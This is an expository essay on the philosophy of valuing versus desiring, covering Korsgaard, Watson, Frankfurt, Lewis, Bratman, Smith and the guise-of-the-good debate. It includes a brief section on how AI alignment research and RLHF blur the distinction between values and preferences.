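# Valuing and Desiring, and the Instrumental Test for Separating Values from Goals

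## Wanting, aiming and valuing: the distinctions the debate uses

People want many things they do not value, and philosophers disagree about how wanting and valuing differ. The question belongs to moral psychology and the theory of value. Clinical psychologists and AI researchers have also taken it up, because they sometimes need to ask people what they value and set aside answers about something else. One way to do this is the instrumental test, a set of questions about whether a person would still attend to something if they could get the results it leads to another way.

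A smoker may want a cigarette and still aim to quit by June. She may also prefer tea to coffee and value being present for her children.

Her craving is a desire, a state that inclines a person towards something whether or not they think it good. She may think the cigarette bad for her in every respect and still want it just as much. Her choice of tea over coffee expresses a preference, which ranks one option above another without specifying why. She may like the taste of tea or sleep badly after coffee, and she could rank tea higher while wanting neither. Quitting by June is a goal, a state of affairs that a person aims to bring about and can finish achieving. By the first of July she will have managed it or she won't. Being present for her children has no deadline. She can fail at it tonight and try again tomorrow, and no single good evening completes it. Valuing it means holding that it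 matters, and the debate is about what that attitude consists of.

The four do not always coincide. Quitting may serve something she values, such as being healthy while the children grow up, or it may only help her win a bet with her brother. She can also value something without desiring it at that moment. By nine in the evening she may want the children to be asleep more than she wants anything else, but it would be odd to conclude that she has stopped valuing her time with them.

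The definition of desire is the least neutral of these. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, report that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that desire is essentially a motivational state, an assumption they call the main dogma about desire. On this view, to desire to hear a symphony is just to be inclined to go and hear it. The rival conception, which they trace back at least to Aristotle, treats desire as a positive evaluation, so wanting to swim in the river involves representing the swim as good in some way. A defender of this conception can grant that the smoker judges the cigarette bad overall, but will add that something about it, such as the relief, must look good to her.

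Preference and valuing also seem to differ in their objects. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, find it plausible that people prefer states of affairs rather than things. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange really prefers having or eating the apple. But love, respect and care can take a person or a thing directly as their object. The smoker values her children, and a ranking of possible evenings seems to describe that poorly.

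### Two distinctions in goodness

The instrumental test relies on an old contrast between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it for the sake of something else. Philosophers have often called these "intrinsic" and "instrumental" value. Korsgaard (1983) argued in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* that this pairing is a mistake because the two words belong to different distinctions.

People can value a thing as an end, for its own sake (final value), or as a means to something else (instrumental value), as they usually value tools, money and chores. A second distinction concerns where a thing's goodness comes from. An intrinsically good thing has its goodness in itself, while an extrinsically good thing gets it from another source. Korsgaard writes that "intrinsic" refers to "the location or source of the goodness", in a passage that Pakaluk reproduces in *Distinguished Distinctions*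 (2007), a blog discussion of whether ancient philosophers made the same distinctions. The proper opposite of "intrinsic" is therefore "extrinsic", and that of "instrumental" is "final".

Philosophers have never settled on a term for the value a thing has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002, revised 2025) still uses "intrinsic value" out of respect for tradition, but concedes that "final value" is probably the better term.

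With the distinctions separated, we can see that a person can value something as an end even though its value depends on conditions outside it. Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat, in a passage that Tucker quotes in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. People who want mink coats would not trade them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas protected better against the cold. They might list the coat with travel or peace of mind among the things they have always wanted, so they do not value it only as a means. Yet nobody would think about coats if human bodies did not respond to cold as they do, and the appeal of mink also depends on economic and symbolic conditions. Korsgaard makes the same point about handsome china and enamelled frying pans, which people choose partly for their own sakes, provided that such things are useful.

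The parka comparison has the same form as the instrumental test. The person can get the coat's main result, warmth, from a parka, and we check whether they still want the coat. If they do, that is evidence that they value the mink for more than its warmth, but not that it would be good in a world without winters.

Korsgaard finds the same structure in Kant, who thought that everyone wants happiness for its own sake, but that happiness is good only when accompanied by a good will. In Pakaluk's discussion, Eric Brown draws a parallel with the Stoics, whom he reads as considering health valuable as an end but not calling it a good, because its value is conditional.

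### The pen and the dress

Coats and frying pans are useful. The pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation has served its purpose, but Shelly Kagan, in a 1998 paper that Tucker also quotes, suggests that its history may now give it value as an end. Kagan writes that the world is richer for the pen's existence and that its destruction would be a loss. The pen's materials don't explain this value, since a second pen from the same maker would be just as well made but would lack it.

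Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of a dress that people value just because it belonged to Princess Diana. They consider the objection that the dress is only a means for admirers to feel connected to her. Their reply distinguishes the cause of an attitude from its content. The wish for a connection may explain how admirers came to value the dress, but it does not follow that they find the dress merely useful for that purpose. The reply is more convincing for another of their examples, a wilderness that no human has touched, because people who could never visit it, and so could have no contact with it, may still value it.

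The two philosophers accept Korsgaard's conclusion but reject one of her arguments for it. She had argued that an end can be extrinsically good because its goodness comes from someone's interest in it. They object that the "source" of a thing's value can mean either the features that make it good or whatever makes those features count. They compare this to chess, where the position on the board makes a move legal only because of conventions that lie outside the board. Similarly, even if human desires confer all value, a person may desire a thing purely for features it has in itself, and its value then rests on those features and is intrinsic. The examples of the dress and the wilderness avoid this objection because people value them for their relation to something else.

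Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) illustrates the remaining combination with a schemer who treats another person as a mere means to his plans, although she has value in herself. The cases are as follows.

| | Its value lies in the thing itself (intrinsic) | Its value comes from something else (extrinsic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Someone values it as an end (final)** | A good will, on Kant's view | The mink coat (Korsgaard), Lincoln's pen (Kagan), Diana's dress (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen) |
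| **Someone values it as a means (instrumental)** | A person whom a schemer uses (Langton) | Money, tools and chores (Korsgaard) |

Not every case of valuing fits the table. Langton describes a man, Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage. He does not value it for its own sake, nor simply for its effects, so his case fits neither row. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, adds a miner who values a canary as a sign of safe air, and a cook who values a cup of sugar as part of a cake. Robert Audi would call the sugar a constitutive means.

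Langton also notices that Korsgaard's scheme mixes the value a thing has with the way people value it. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone knew of it. Money has only instrumental value, but a miser values it for its own sake. The miser would presumably pass the instrumental test, since he would still want his coins even if he were promised everything they could buy. So the test can at best show that a person values something as an end, not that the thing deserves to be valued that way.

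Tucker denies that anything like the pen, the dress or the coat belongs in the top right-hand cell. He argues that if the pen is valuable for its own sake, this is because it was once a valuable means, and it was a valuable means because what it brought about was valuable. So the pen is valuable because something else is, and Tucker argues that every account of final value his opponents have offered excludes value with that origin. He would call it sentimental value instead. The dress needs an extra premise, since its admirers do not value it for having been useful. Tucker says its value depends on the value of Diana's life and would change if she had been a villain. A similar premise looks weaker for a gun from the battle of Verdun, another relic on Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's list. The gun seems to owe its interest to the importance of the battle, and a battle can be important without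 anything about it being good.

Even if Tucker is right about which things are worth caring about for their own sake, his conclusion doesn't explain what people are doing when they care in that way. Tenen looks for an account of valuing something for its own sake that leaves open whether a family heirloom can deserve it, and he finds that the obvious candidates fail. For instance, regarding something as irreplaceable is neither necessary nor sufficient for valuing it for its own sake. A person may value a pleasure for its own sake and happily accept another just like it, while Candace, in one of Tenen's cases, regards her partner's ring as irreplaceable but values it only because it gives her partner joy.

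### Choices, preferences and values in practice

Welfare economists commonly infer what benefits people from what they choose. In the simplest version, a person who buys cigarettes shows that she prefers them to the money, and satisfying that preference counts as making her better off. Lauria and Deonna remark that standard views of decision making in economics build on the motivational conception of desire. This can miss differences between choices. The same smoker may buy cigarettes on Monday and nicotine patches on Tuesday, and her receipts won't show which purchase answered a craving and which served something she thinks matters. Many economists know this and no longer treat every choice as evidence of what benefits the person, but they need some account of which choices to give less weight.

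Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value, blurs its terms in a similar way. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers published up to November 2023 and analysed 85 of them in full. They found definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow", where papers gave one at all. Some researchers meant the coordination of objective functions, the mathematical quantities that a system is designed to maximise. Others meant a broad social aim with little direction on how to reach it, and one group worked with preferences among norms. The review does not show that researchers use "value", "goal" and "preference" as synonyms, but its own screening rule admitted papers on building "human values or preferences" into technology without separating the two.

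Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) complain in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that alignment researchers rarely address the difference between values and preferences, and they name desires and intentions as other possible targets for alignment. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and its predictions serve as the reward in training. The picks don't record people's reasons, so a deep moral commitment and a passing taste in wording enter the data in the same form.

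To see what the comparisons leave out, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 written answers in which people from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and every other value in less than 25%. But respondents did not all mean the same thing by truthfulness. Some meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted the model to give unpopular views. Many also distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request, which they could not have expressed by choosing between two answers.

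These figures need some care, because the answers averaged 40 words and the authors treat them as top-of-mind responses. Two human coders who independently sorted a sample agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Another limitation is that the coding records whether a person asked for truthfulness but not whether they wanted it for its own sake, which is the distinction that matters most here. It would count a nurse who wants accurate answers because errors would harm her patients the same as someone who thinks a machine should never deceive anybody.

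Theories of valuing differ over how to distinguish it from desiring. Gary Watson ties valuing to judgement about what is good, and holds that it can conflict with what a person most wants. David Lewis argued that to value something is to desire to desire it. Defenders of the guise of the good hold that whatever a person desires already appears to them as good in some way, which makes any sharp separation of the two doubtful. Elizabeth Anderson treats valuing as a family of attitudes that includes love, respect and admiration. In acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of behavioural psychotherapy, clinicians describe values as directions that a person can keep following but never finish. The designers of Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure in which a chatbot interviews people about their values, look for lasting patterns of attention that a person regards as part of living well. Theorists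 of AI agents mostly don't use a separate notion of valuing and speak of terminal goals, the outcomes that an agent pursues for their own sake.

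## Valuing as a judgement or as a kind of desire

Gary Watson separated valuing from desiring to defend an old definition of freedom, on which a person is free to the extent that she can do or get what she wants. Critics pointed to kleptomaniacs, addicts and people with phobias. A kleptomaniac who pockets a scarf does so on purpose, and in some sense he wants to, so he seems to be free under this definition. Watson (1975) replied in *Free Agency* that "what one most wants" is ambiguous. It can mean what a person desires most strongly or what he values most. In the second sense, the kleptomaniac fails to get what he most wants, because his own desire prevents him.

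### Watson's two systems

This reply requires that what a person values can differ from what she desires. Watson borrowed from Plato the idea that valuing and desiring have different sources, and he explained it with decision theory. A decision theorist's ideal agent gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, weights the numbers by probability, and picks the action with the best expected result. On the view Watson attributes to Hume, reason only does the calculation and doesn't supply the numbers. On Plato's view, reason also supplies the numbers, by judging what is good. To judge something good is already to want it to some degree, so reason can move a person to act. But appetites and emotions can move her too, and they arise regardless of what she judges good. For example, hunger makes her want to eat even if she thinks eating now is a bad idea.

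In Watson's terms, a person's valuational system is the set of considerations that combine with her factual beliefs to yield a judgement about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is the set of considerations that move her to act. The two must largely overlap. If someone never felt any inclination to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence that she did not hold it.

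A person can desire something without valuing it, though. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player suffering a humiliating defeat wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. Watson holds that they see no value at all in these acts, rather than a little value that other considerations outweigh. Defenders of the guise of the good would dispute this. He thinks a lasting desire can be just as alien to the person who has it. A man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil sees no loss in denying them, whereas a man who chooses celibacy as the more fulfilling life can admit that he is giving something up.

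Watson concedes that such cases may be rare. More often people value what they desire, but less than the strength of the desire would suggest. He also grants that any nagging desire provides a reason of a sort, since satisfying it would end the discomfort. But this is only a reason to get rid of the desire, and a tranquilliser or a cold shower might do that just as well. The argument has the same form as the instrumental test, since the squash player would have no reason left to hit anyone if there were another way to calm down.

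The source of a want, rather than its object, shows whether it is a value. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she needs nourishment or because she enjoys it. Watson doesn't think that appetites always conflict with values. Most people would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules fed them and they never felt hungry again, because part of what they value about dinner is eating it with an appetite.

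Watson says that a person's values are the principles and ends that she "articulates as definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life" in a cool moment and without deceiving herself. He admits that it is something of a fiction that most people have a worked-out conception of the good. The cool moment is necessary because a desire, like alcohol, can colour a person's judgement for as long as it lasts. Even calm evaluative language can mislead. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may still call it wicked, and feel guilty at the thought of it, after she has stopped seeing any justification for staying married. Watson classes this aversion with the appetites because it persists independently of what she now judges, but an interviewer could easily mistake it for a value.

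Watson's explanation of unfree action is less complete than his account of valuing. He holds that compulsive behaviour is unfree because the desires behind it operate more or less independently of the person's evaluations. But a dieter who takes a second slice of cake also acts against her judgement, and we would hesitate to class her with a kleptomaniac. Watson acknowledges that his distinction does not separate weakness of will from compulsion, and that further argument is needed to show that the unfree agent is unable to do what she values.

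### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt had discussed similar cases four years earlier, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", without appealing to judgements about the good. People have desires about the world, such as a desire for a drink, and also desires about those desires. A person's will, in Frankfurt's terms, is the desire that moves her all the way to action. When she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition. He calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton.

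Frankfurt's best-known example is a reluctant addict who wants the drug, but also wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to be the one she acts on. When she gives in to the craving, she acts on a desire of her own, but the teaching notes *Frankfurt's Theory* explain that her will is not the will she wants and she is powerless to change it. The case also arises outside thought experiments. In *What Is It Like to Be an Addict?*, Flanagan recounts giving a talk of that title to philosophers and psychologists in the years after he had been through rehab.

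Watson would say instead that the addict judges that she should abstain, and that the craving moves her despite that judgement. Both descriptions fit her, so we can't use the example to decide between them unless we change some of its details.

Frankfurt was trying to explain freedom, and he later denied that his idea of a desire being a person's own could explain what valuing is. David Lewis used the same structure to explain valuing in a 1989 symposium, Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value*. The summary of the reprinted paper, Lewis (2009), *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as anything of the right kind that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal, which leaves open what kind of attitude valuing is. Lewis denied that it is a belief, because a person could hold the belief and feel indifferent or even hostile, so nothing in the idea of valuing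 would explain why it is a favourable attitude. He inferred that valuing is a kind of desire, but not just any desire, since an addict may crave his high and hate himself for craving it. Lewis concluded that to value something is to desire to desire it, so the addict values the ordinary sober life he wants to want.

This theory is attractive because it needs no separate faculty with motives of its own. Since desires move people, it also explains how values come to matter to those who hold them. But it seems to count too many things as valuing. Frankfurt imagined a man who is curious about addiction and wants to know what it is like to crave heroin, although he may have no wish to act on the craving. He desires to desire heroin, but it would be strange to say that he values it. Frankfurt's own notion of a second-order volition excludes him, because he does not want the craving to move him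 to act.

Suppose the reluctant addict wants to lose her craving only because her employer has started testing for drugs. She desires to desire sobriety, but she may see no point in it except keeping her job. Someone who accepts Lewis's theory could require that she want the new desire for its own sake. We would then need to distinguish wanting a desire as an end from wanting it as a means, and we would have to apply the instrumental test one level up, to her reasons for wanting to change.

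Bratman, in *Valuing and the Will* (2000), proposed that valuing is a matter of policy. A policy in his sense is a standing intention, like the intention always to wear a seat belt, and the relevant policies concern what to treat as a reason when deliberating. The reluctant addict, on this view, has a policy of giving her craving no weight. She may plan around it, for example by walking home along a street where nobody sells drugs, but she doesn't count it in favour of buying any. (The attentional policies of Moral Graph Elicitation are also standing ways of approaching a choice, though they concern what a person attends to.)

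*Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, by Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith, sets out Bratman's reasons for thinking that people need such policies. One is that a person's desires and beliefs conflict with each other and she has to manage them. Another is that the world offers more good things than anyone can pursue. A student might judge nursing and music equally worthwhile as careers. If she settles on music, and for years treats the chance to play as a reason to move house or turn down other work, she seems to value music in a way that she does not value nursing. Her judgement about the worth of the two careers has not changed, so Watson's account has difficulty explaining the difference.

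### The regress and who is subject to it

Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that second-order volitions are themselves only desires. Adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire without giving any of them special standing. The reluctant addict wants her desire to abstain to win, but she might also wish she were more easygoing and cared less about which of her desires won. If a desire counts as her own only when a higher one endorses it, we need an even higher one to decide between these two, then another above that, and so on.

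Frankfurt had anticipated this and answered that a person can identify decisively with one of her first-order desires, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving her no further question to ask. Watson calls the reply either lame or a sign that higher-order volitions are not the fundamental notion. If she is merely refusing to go on, her refusal is arbitrary. If her commitment is what matters, she can commit directly to a course of action, such as staying sober, and the hierarchy is unnecessary. He thinks this is closer to how people deliberate. They mostly ask what is worth doing, and they often come to value things they had never wanted before. Second-order volitions then follow, since an addict's reasons for staying sober are also reasons for wanting her craving not to determine what she does.

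Frankfurt later added that a person must be satisfied with the higher-order desire, meaning that they have no aversion to it at a still higher order. Sayre-McCord and Smith report that many philosophers found this insufficient, because an unopposed desire can still be arbitrary if the person may simply never have thought about it. The problem is at least as serious for Lewis, who has to explain why second-order desires in particular should constitute valuing.

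Bratman has a better answer, which is that a policy gets its authority from organising a person's life over time and doesn't need endorsement from a higher-order attitude. Sayre-McCord and Smith respond with a dilemma about whether someone could have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that it isn't one. If she could, merely acting as if it were a reason would not make the desire her own in any important sense. If she couldn't, they suspect that having the policy amounts to making the evaluative judgement that Bratman hoped to avoid.

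The dilemma seems to show that valuing requires some favourable judgement, but not that the judgement is sufficient. The student who chose music believes that music is worthwhile, as the argument requires, but she believes the same of nursing. Her policy distinguishes the two in a way that her beliefs do not. A defender of Bratman could therefore keep the role he gives to policies while accepting the rest of the argument.

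Piper (1985), in *Two Conceptions of the Self*, agrees with Watson's objection to Frankfurt but thinks that it applies to Watson too. She argues that running out of stamina does not give authority to the last desire a person examined, just as refusing to consider an opponent's view does not settle who has won the argument. Watson says that values define a "defensible" life, but calling an end defensible does not make it so. Someone might sincerely say that howling at the moon defines the good life for her. Unless Watson can say why such ends are rational, he has moved the regress from desires to values without stopping it. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter of Piper's later book, repeats the charge against Watson and adds that Frankfurt's more recent refinements do not help his side either.

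Watson's paper contains a partial answer. He argues that a person can't coherently step back from all her values at once, because she can reject some only from the standpoint of others. This does not justify the values she ends up with. But someone can value a thing without justification, and a person who gives that sincere answer about howling at the moon presumably does value it. Piper's argument therefore does more damage to Watson's claim that values have a special authority than to his claim about what valuing is.

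Her other criticism is harder to answer. Piper says that if a person has two independent sources of motivation, it is an open question which one she identifies with on a given occasion, and Watson simply assumes that she identifies with reason. An addict going out to buy a drug may borrow money, make phone calls and cross the city, so she too has an outcome in mind and works to bring it about. For Piper, whichever source is moving the addict at that moment expresses her self. The addict's reason may lead her to reproach herself afterwards, and if she abstains she may feel frustrated and alienated, but Watson's account gives no way to decide which source is the one she identifies with. If the two were equally strong, she might be as paralysed as Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical bales of hay. Piper's own remedy, which she takes in outline from Kant, is a self that reason alone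 motivates and unifies.

Watson conceded much of this point in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), which cites Piper's paper. A person may do something she does not judge best because it is fun or thrilling, and do it without compunction. For example, someone might play cards until four in the morning before a day's work. She cheerfully admits that going to bed would be better, but keeps playing. She isn't acting under compulsion, and she doesn't feel taken over by an alien force. Watson called such cases perverse, but he accepted that people in them can be fully behind what they do. He also acknowledged that his earlier paper had conflated valuing with judging good, and that a person can fail to value what she judges valuable.

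This concession does not affect the case of the mother in the bathroom, since she neither values drowning her child nor stands behind the urge to do it. Watson gave up the idea that a person's considered judgement always shows where she stands. This matters to anyone who tries to discover people's values by asking for their considered judgements, because the card player would answer sincerely but leave out something she cares about.

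### Belief with desire added

Michael Smith's "Valuing: Desiring or Believing?" (1992) argues that to value something is to believe it desirable, which means roughly that one's desire for it would survive experience, information and reflection. This gives some content to the word "good", which Piper had complained that Watson left unexplained. It also avoids the hierarchy of desires, because the test is whether a desire would withstand rational scrutiny, whatever its order. The reluctant addict values sobriety because she believes that she would still want it after thinking everything through, and she believes that she would no longer want the drug.

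Smith later decided that this was too purely a matter of belief. In his paper with Sayre-McCord, a person values something when she desires it and believes that it is good or desirable. Sayre-McCord and Smith argue that the belief is necessary by imagining someone who wants one of her desires to be effective but thinks that the desire, the second-order desire, or both would not survive reflection. They find it hard to believe that she values what she desires. They are surely right about the heroin tourist, who could satisfy every condition on second-order desire and still think heroin worthless. They say less about why the desire is necessary.

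They also separate whether a desire belongs to a person from whether she values its object, two questions that Frankfurt's approach tends to merge. For them, whether a desire belongs to her depends on how stable it is. If an addict's craving lasts for years and shapes most of what she does, it is part of who she is, even if she wishes it weren't. Her wish to be rid of it is also part of who she is if it is equally stable. The addict crossing the city can therefore be acting on a desire of her own without valuing the drug she is going to buy. This seems a more accurate description of addiction than one that treats the craving as foreign to her, and it removes some of the motivation for Piper's criticism.

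Huckleberry Finn is an awkward case for the belief condition. He helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is making things worse, since he thinks of Jim as Miss Watson's property. Sayre-McCord and Smith hold that Huck acts freely, because he is responding to the evidence of his and Jim's common humanity. But if valuing requires believing that what one desires is good, it is doubtful whether Huck values Jim's freedom. Elizabeth Anderson's view, on which valuing includes attitudes such as love and respect, would make it easier to say that he values Jim.

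### Judging something good and not caring

The theories disagree most clearly about a person who judges something good but is unmoved by it. Suppose a retired teacher believes that helping adults learn to read is good, has time to do it, and finds that she doesn't care.

| Account of valuing | Does the teacher value the work? |
| --- | --- |
| Watson, 1975 | Probably not. To think something good is already to want it, so if she never feels any inclination in suitable circumstances, that counts against her having the value. |
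| Watson, 1987 | No. She judges the work valuable but fails to value it. |
| Frankfurt | His theory gives no verdict on valuing. Her judgement does not by itself amount to a second-order volition. |
| Lewis | Only if she wants to want to do it. If her indifference doesn't bother her, she does not value the work, even if she correctly judges it to be a value. |
| Bratman | Only if she has a policy of giving it weight when she decides what to do. |
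| Smith, 1992 | Yes. But she is irrational in so far as she lacks the desire that her belief calls for. |
| Sayre-McCord and Smith | No, because the desire is missing. |

Smith had argued for the charge of irrationality in the 1989 symposium. People deliberate about which option is desirable in order to act on the answer. If someone could coherently think "yes, this is desirable, but so what?", she would need something further to motivate her, perhaps a desire to do whatever is desirable. But that desire would have to enter her deliberation through another judgement, that it is desirable to do what is desirable, and she could think "so what?" about that too. Smith concludes that judging an option desirable must normally bring some desire for it by itself.

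He has to say "normally" because Michael Stocker observed that tiredness, illness, despair or a sense of futility can leave a person without the will to pursue a good they fully see. Stocker denied that this is always a sign of irrationality. Smith answers that a perfectly rational agent would not be affected in this way, and that the same conditions also stop people from drawing ordinary inferences. His answer is plausible if the teacher is depressed, but less plausible if she is in good spirits and spends her afternoons gardening.

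Smith takes a related difficulty from Philippa Foot. A person can know that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person letter and not care, without being irrational. She recognises the norm but has not embraced it. Smith wants to show that moral judgements are different, but some everyday talk about what is good seems to resemble etiquette. A man may sincerely say that opera is one of the great human achievements, yet never want to hear one. On the 1992 theory, whether he values opera depends largely on what he believes. If he thinks that after full reflection he would want to go, he values it and is failing by his own standards. If he is only reporting its standing among people who know about music, he has recognised a norm without embracing it. He could say "opera is valuable" in either case. An interviewer could ask whether he wishes he liked opera, which is roughly Lewis's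 criterion, or whether he has ever taken it into account when planning an evening, which is closer to Bratman's.

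## The view that every desire already involves valuing

The man who praises opera but never wants to hear one judges something good without desiring it. Watson's distinction requires that people can also desire something without judging it good, as his humiliated squash player does. Many philosophers have thought such desires impossible. They accept the guise of the good, which Orsi describes in *The modern guise of the good* as the thesis that whatever a person desires or intentionally does seems good to them in some respect.

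Orsi published a book-length history of the thesis in 2023. *The Guise of the Good*, Must's notice of that book for the University of Tartu, traces the idea back to Socrates, who thought that nobody willingly acts badly, and reports that most philosophers in history would have agreed. Hobbes was an exception, because he held that people call things good because they desire them, so an object's goodness can't explain why anyone wants it. According to Orsi, the thesis fell into relative obscurity after Kant, until Elizabeth Anscombe revived interest in it with *Intention* (1957).

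"Good" is used here in a wide sense that doesn't require the thing to be morally good or better than the alternatives. Someone who stays in bed knowing she should get up fits the thesis if the warmth appeals to her, and so does a burglar who wants the money.

### Desire or action, belief or appearance

Philosophers can accept the claim about action without the claim about desire. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, describes opponents who connect the two by holding that people act intentionally only out of desire, and that to desire an outcome is to see value in it. Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, defends only the claim about action. His thesis doesn't cover urges that nobody acts on, such as that of Watson's squash player, who never swings at his opponent. Only the claim about desire therefore conflicts with Watson's description.

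Raz thinks that people can knowingly do something without seeing any good in it. He imagines Ignatius, who bombs an airliner to destroy incriminating documents, certain that everyone on board will die. Raz holds that Ignatius kills them intentionally but need not see any good in their deaths, as long as he sees some good in destroying the documents.

Defenders also disagree about what "seeming good" involves. Raz takes it to be a belief, though not necessarily one the person is thinking about. For example, he believes that his mother was 30 when he was born, but says he probably hasn't thought about it for some twenty years. Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, a survey with the same title as Velleman's paper, prefers to treat it as an appearance. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, the object of a desire can appear good to a person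 who believes there is nothing good about it.

A further dispute concerns how goodness figures in the appearance. *What is the attitude of desire?* defends the view that a desire to swim presents it as true that swimming would be good. On the rival view, which Tenenbaum favours, the desire presents swimming as good, but goodness is not part of what the person represents. The difference matters because a creature that lacks the idea of goodness could more easily have the second kind of desire.

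### Mud, green books and radios

Anscombe's argument starts from the question "What do you want that for?" In Tenenbaum's example, someone is pumping water so that it will travel another mile south, and we still want to know why it should go south. If he says that the water will reach children who have no other clean supply, we can stop asking. Anscombe called this kind of answer a desirability characterisation. If someone wants a saucer of mud but can't say what is desirable about having it, we can't make sense of what he is doing.

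The mud may be puzzling only because the man hasn't told us what he means to do with it. Another of Anscombe's examples avoids this problem. Someone hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof, and says he did it for no particular reason. We know exactly what he wanted to do, but it is still unintelligible.

Warren Quinn imagines a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he has no interest in music or in anything else connected with having a radio on. On the motivational conception of desire that Lauria and Deonna describe, he would genuinely want the radios on. Quinn argues that such a disposition does nothing to make his behaviour reasonable, even from his own point of view. Defenders of the guise of the good say that he sees nothing good in turning on the radio.

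The example seems to show that the motivational conception leaves something out, but it is less clear that this is an appearance of goodness. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in the merely behavioural sense of being disposed to try to get it from being genuinely attracted to it. The radio man could be disposed to turn on radios without being attracted to doing so. Velleman warns against treating attraction as an opinion about a thing's merits. A man can find his dinner indigestible just by having a cramp, without any view about the dinner, and perhaps a person can find something attractive just by being drawn to it.

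Raz offers an argument that doesn't depend on odd cases. People who act intentionally know what they are doing, but a person can also know that he is falling downstairs, which is not an intentional action. An intentional action differs because the person does it on the basis of his beliefs about it, and those beliefs guide him until he has finished. Raz thinks this suggests that the person approves of the action in light of those beliefs, and value is what people approve of. He compares this to fear, which consists partly of the thought that one is in danger.

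The step from guidance to approval is the weak point. Raz tests it against two people who would deny that they saw any value in what they did. A miner votes against closing his colliery, saying "No hope. Just principles." Raz replies that an action can be good because a principle requires it, so the miner's denial relies on a narrower sense of "good". Johnny, an adult in the bath, announces that he is a fish and slaps the water because that is what fish do. Raz thinks Johnny believes there is some good in play-acting, even if he won't say so. Raz admits that his main ground for attributing this belief to Johnny is the thesis itself, but he compares this to inferring that someone believes his brother is unmarried from his belief that his brother is a bachelor. Raz concedes that the comparison helps only if the thesis is already secure.

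Raz allows exceptions. People run a hand through their hair for no purpose. Rachel, a kleptomaniac, steals a tin of pickled gherkins from a supermarket and denies that she saw any reason to take it, and Raz believes her. He therefore restricts the thesis to actions people perform with a separate intention, one they could have had without yet acting on it, such as an intention to fly to New York next week. He thinks Rachel's act is intentional only to a degree, because her condition interferes with her normal powers of agency.

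Tenenbaum argues from a parallel with belief. To believe something is to take it to be true, which is why something is wrong with saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it." If acting is taking something to be good in the same sense, the view has the appeal that one theory can cover both reasoning about facts and reasoning about what to do. A desire is then like a visual appearance, which a person can accept or reject, and an intention is like the belief she forms when she accepts one. This argument will not persuade anyone who already thinks that desires and beliefs have little in common, and Tenenbaum grants that rejecting this account of belief would remove an important motivation for the thesis.

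### Wanting what is bad

Michael Stocker complained in "Desiring the Bad" (1979) that most philosophers assumed that "the good and only the good attracts". He argued that the good sometimes fails to attract people who are tired or in despair, and he also denied that only the good attracts. According to Velleman, Stocker observed that people often desire things they regard as worthless or even harmful, and desire them as such. For example, someone in a self-destructive mood may want to do something because it will hurt her.

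Velleman tries to explain how a person can want something because it is bad. Believing and fantasising both represent something as true, but only belief aims to get the truth right. A person can suppose for the sake of argument that she is five inches taller than she is, but she can't believe it. Desires, wishes and hopes all represent something as a thing to bring about. If desire also aimed to get right what deserves to happen, wanting something because it is bad would be as impossible as believing something because it is false. But Velleman thinks that desire aims only at what is attainable, since people can wish for the impossible but can't desire it. So a person who desires something can be said to treat it as good, but this doesn't mean that she judges it good.

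This is a serious objection to the version that requires a belief. It is weaker against Tenenbaum's version, because appearances don't respond to evidence as beliefs do. A stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Velleman could answer that eyesight still has the function of showing people how things are, while desire has no comparable function. Ashley Shaw, in a paper accepted in 2020, argues that basic desires do have such a function, which is to attune people to their reasons for action. That is plausible for thirst but harder to believe about an urge to smash plates.

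Much of the argument has been about Satan, who in *Paradise Lost* resolves "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe thought this made sense if Satan sees goodness as slavish and values the liberty of refusing to submit. Velleman finds her Satan rather sappy, since someone who rejects the good for the sake of liberty and glory is still pursuing good things. Tenenbaum replies that Satan shows no taste for foul food, boring activities or badly played music, so he is drawn to moral badness and not to badness as such. Fremstedal (2023) adds that even if such evil is conceptually possible, it may never have occurred.

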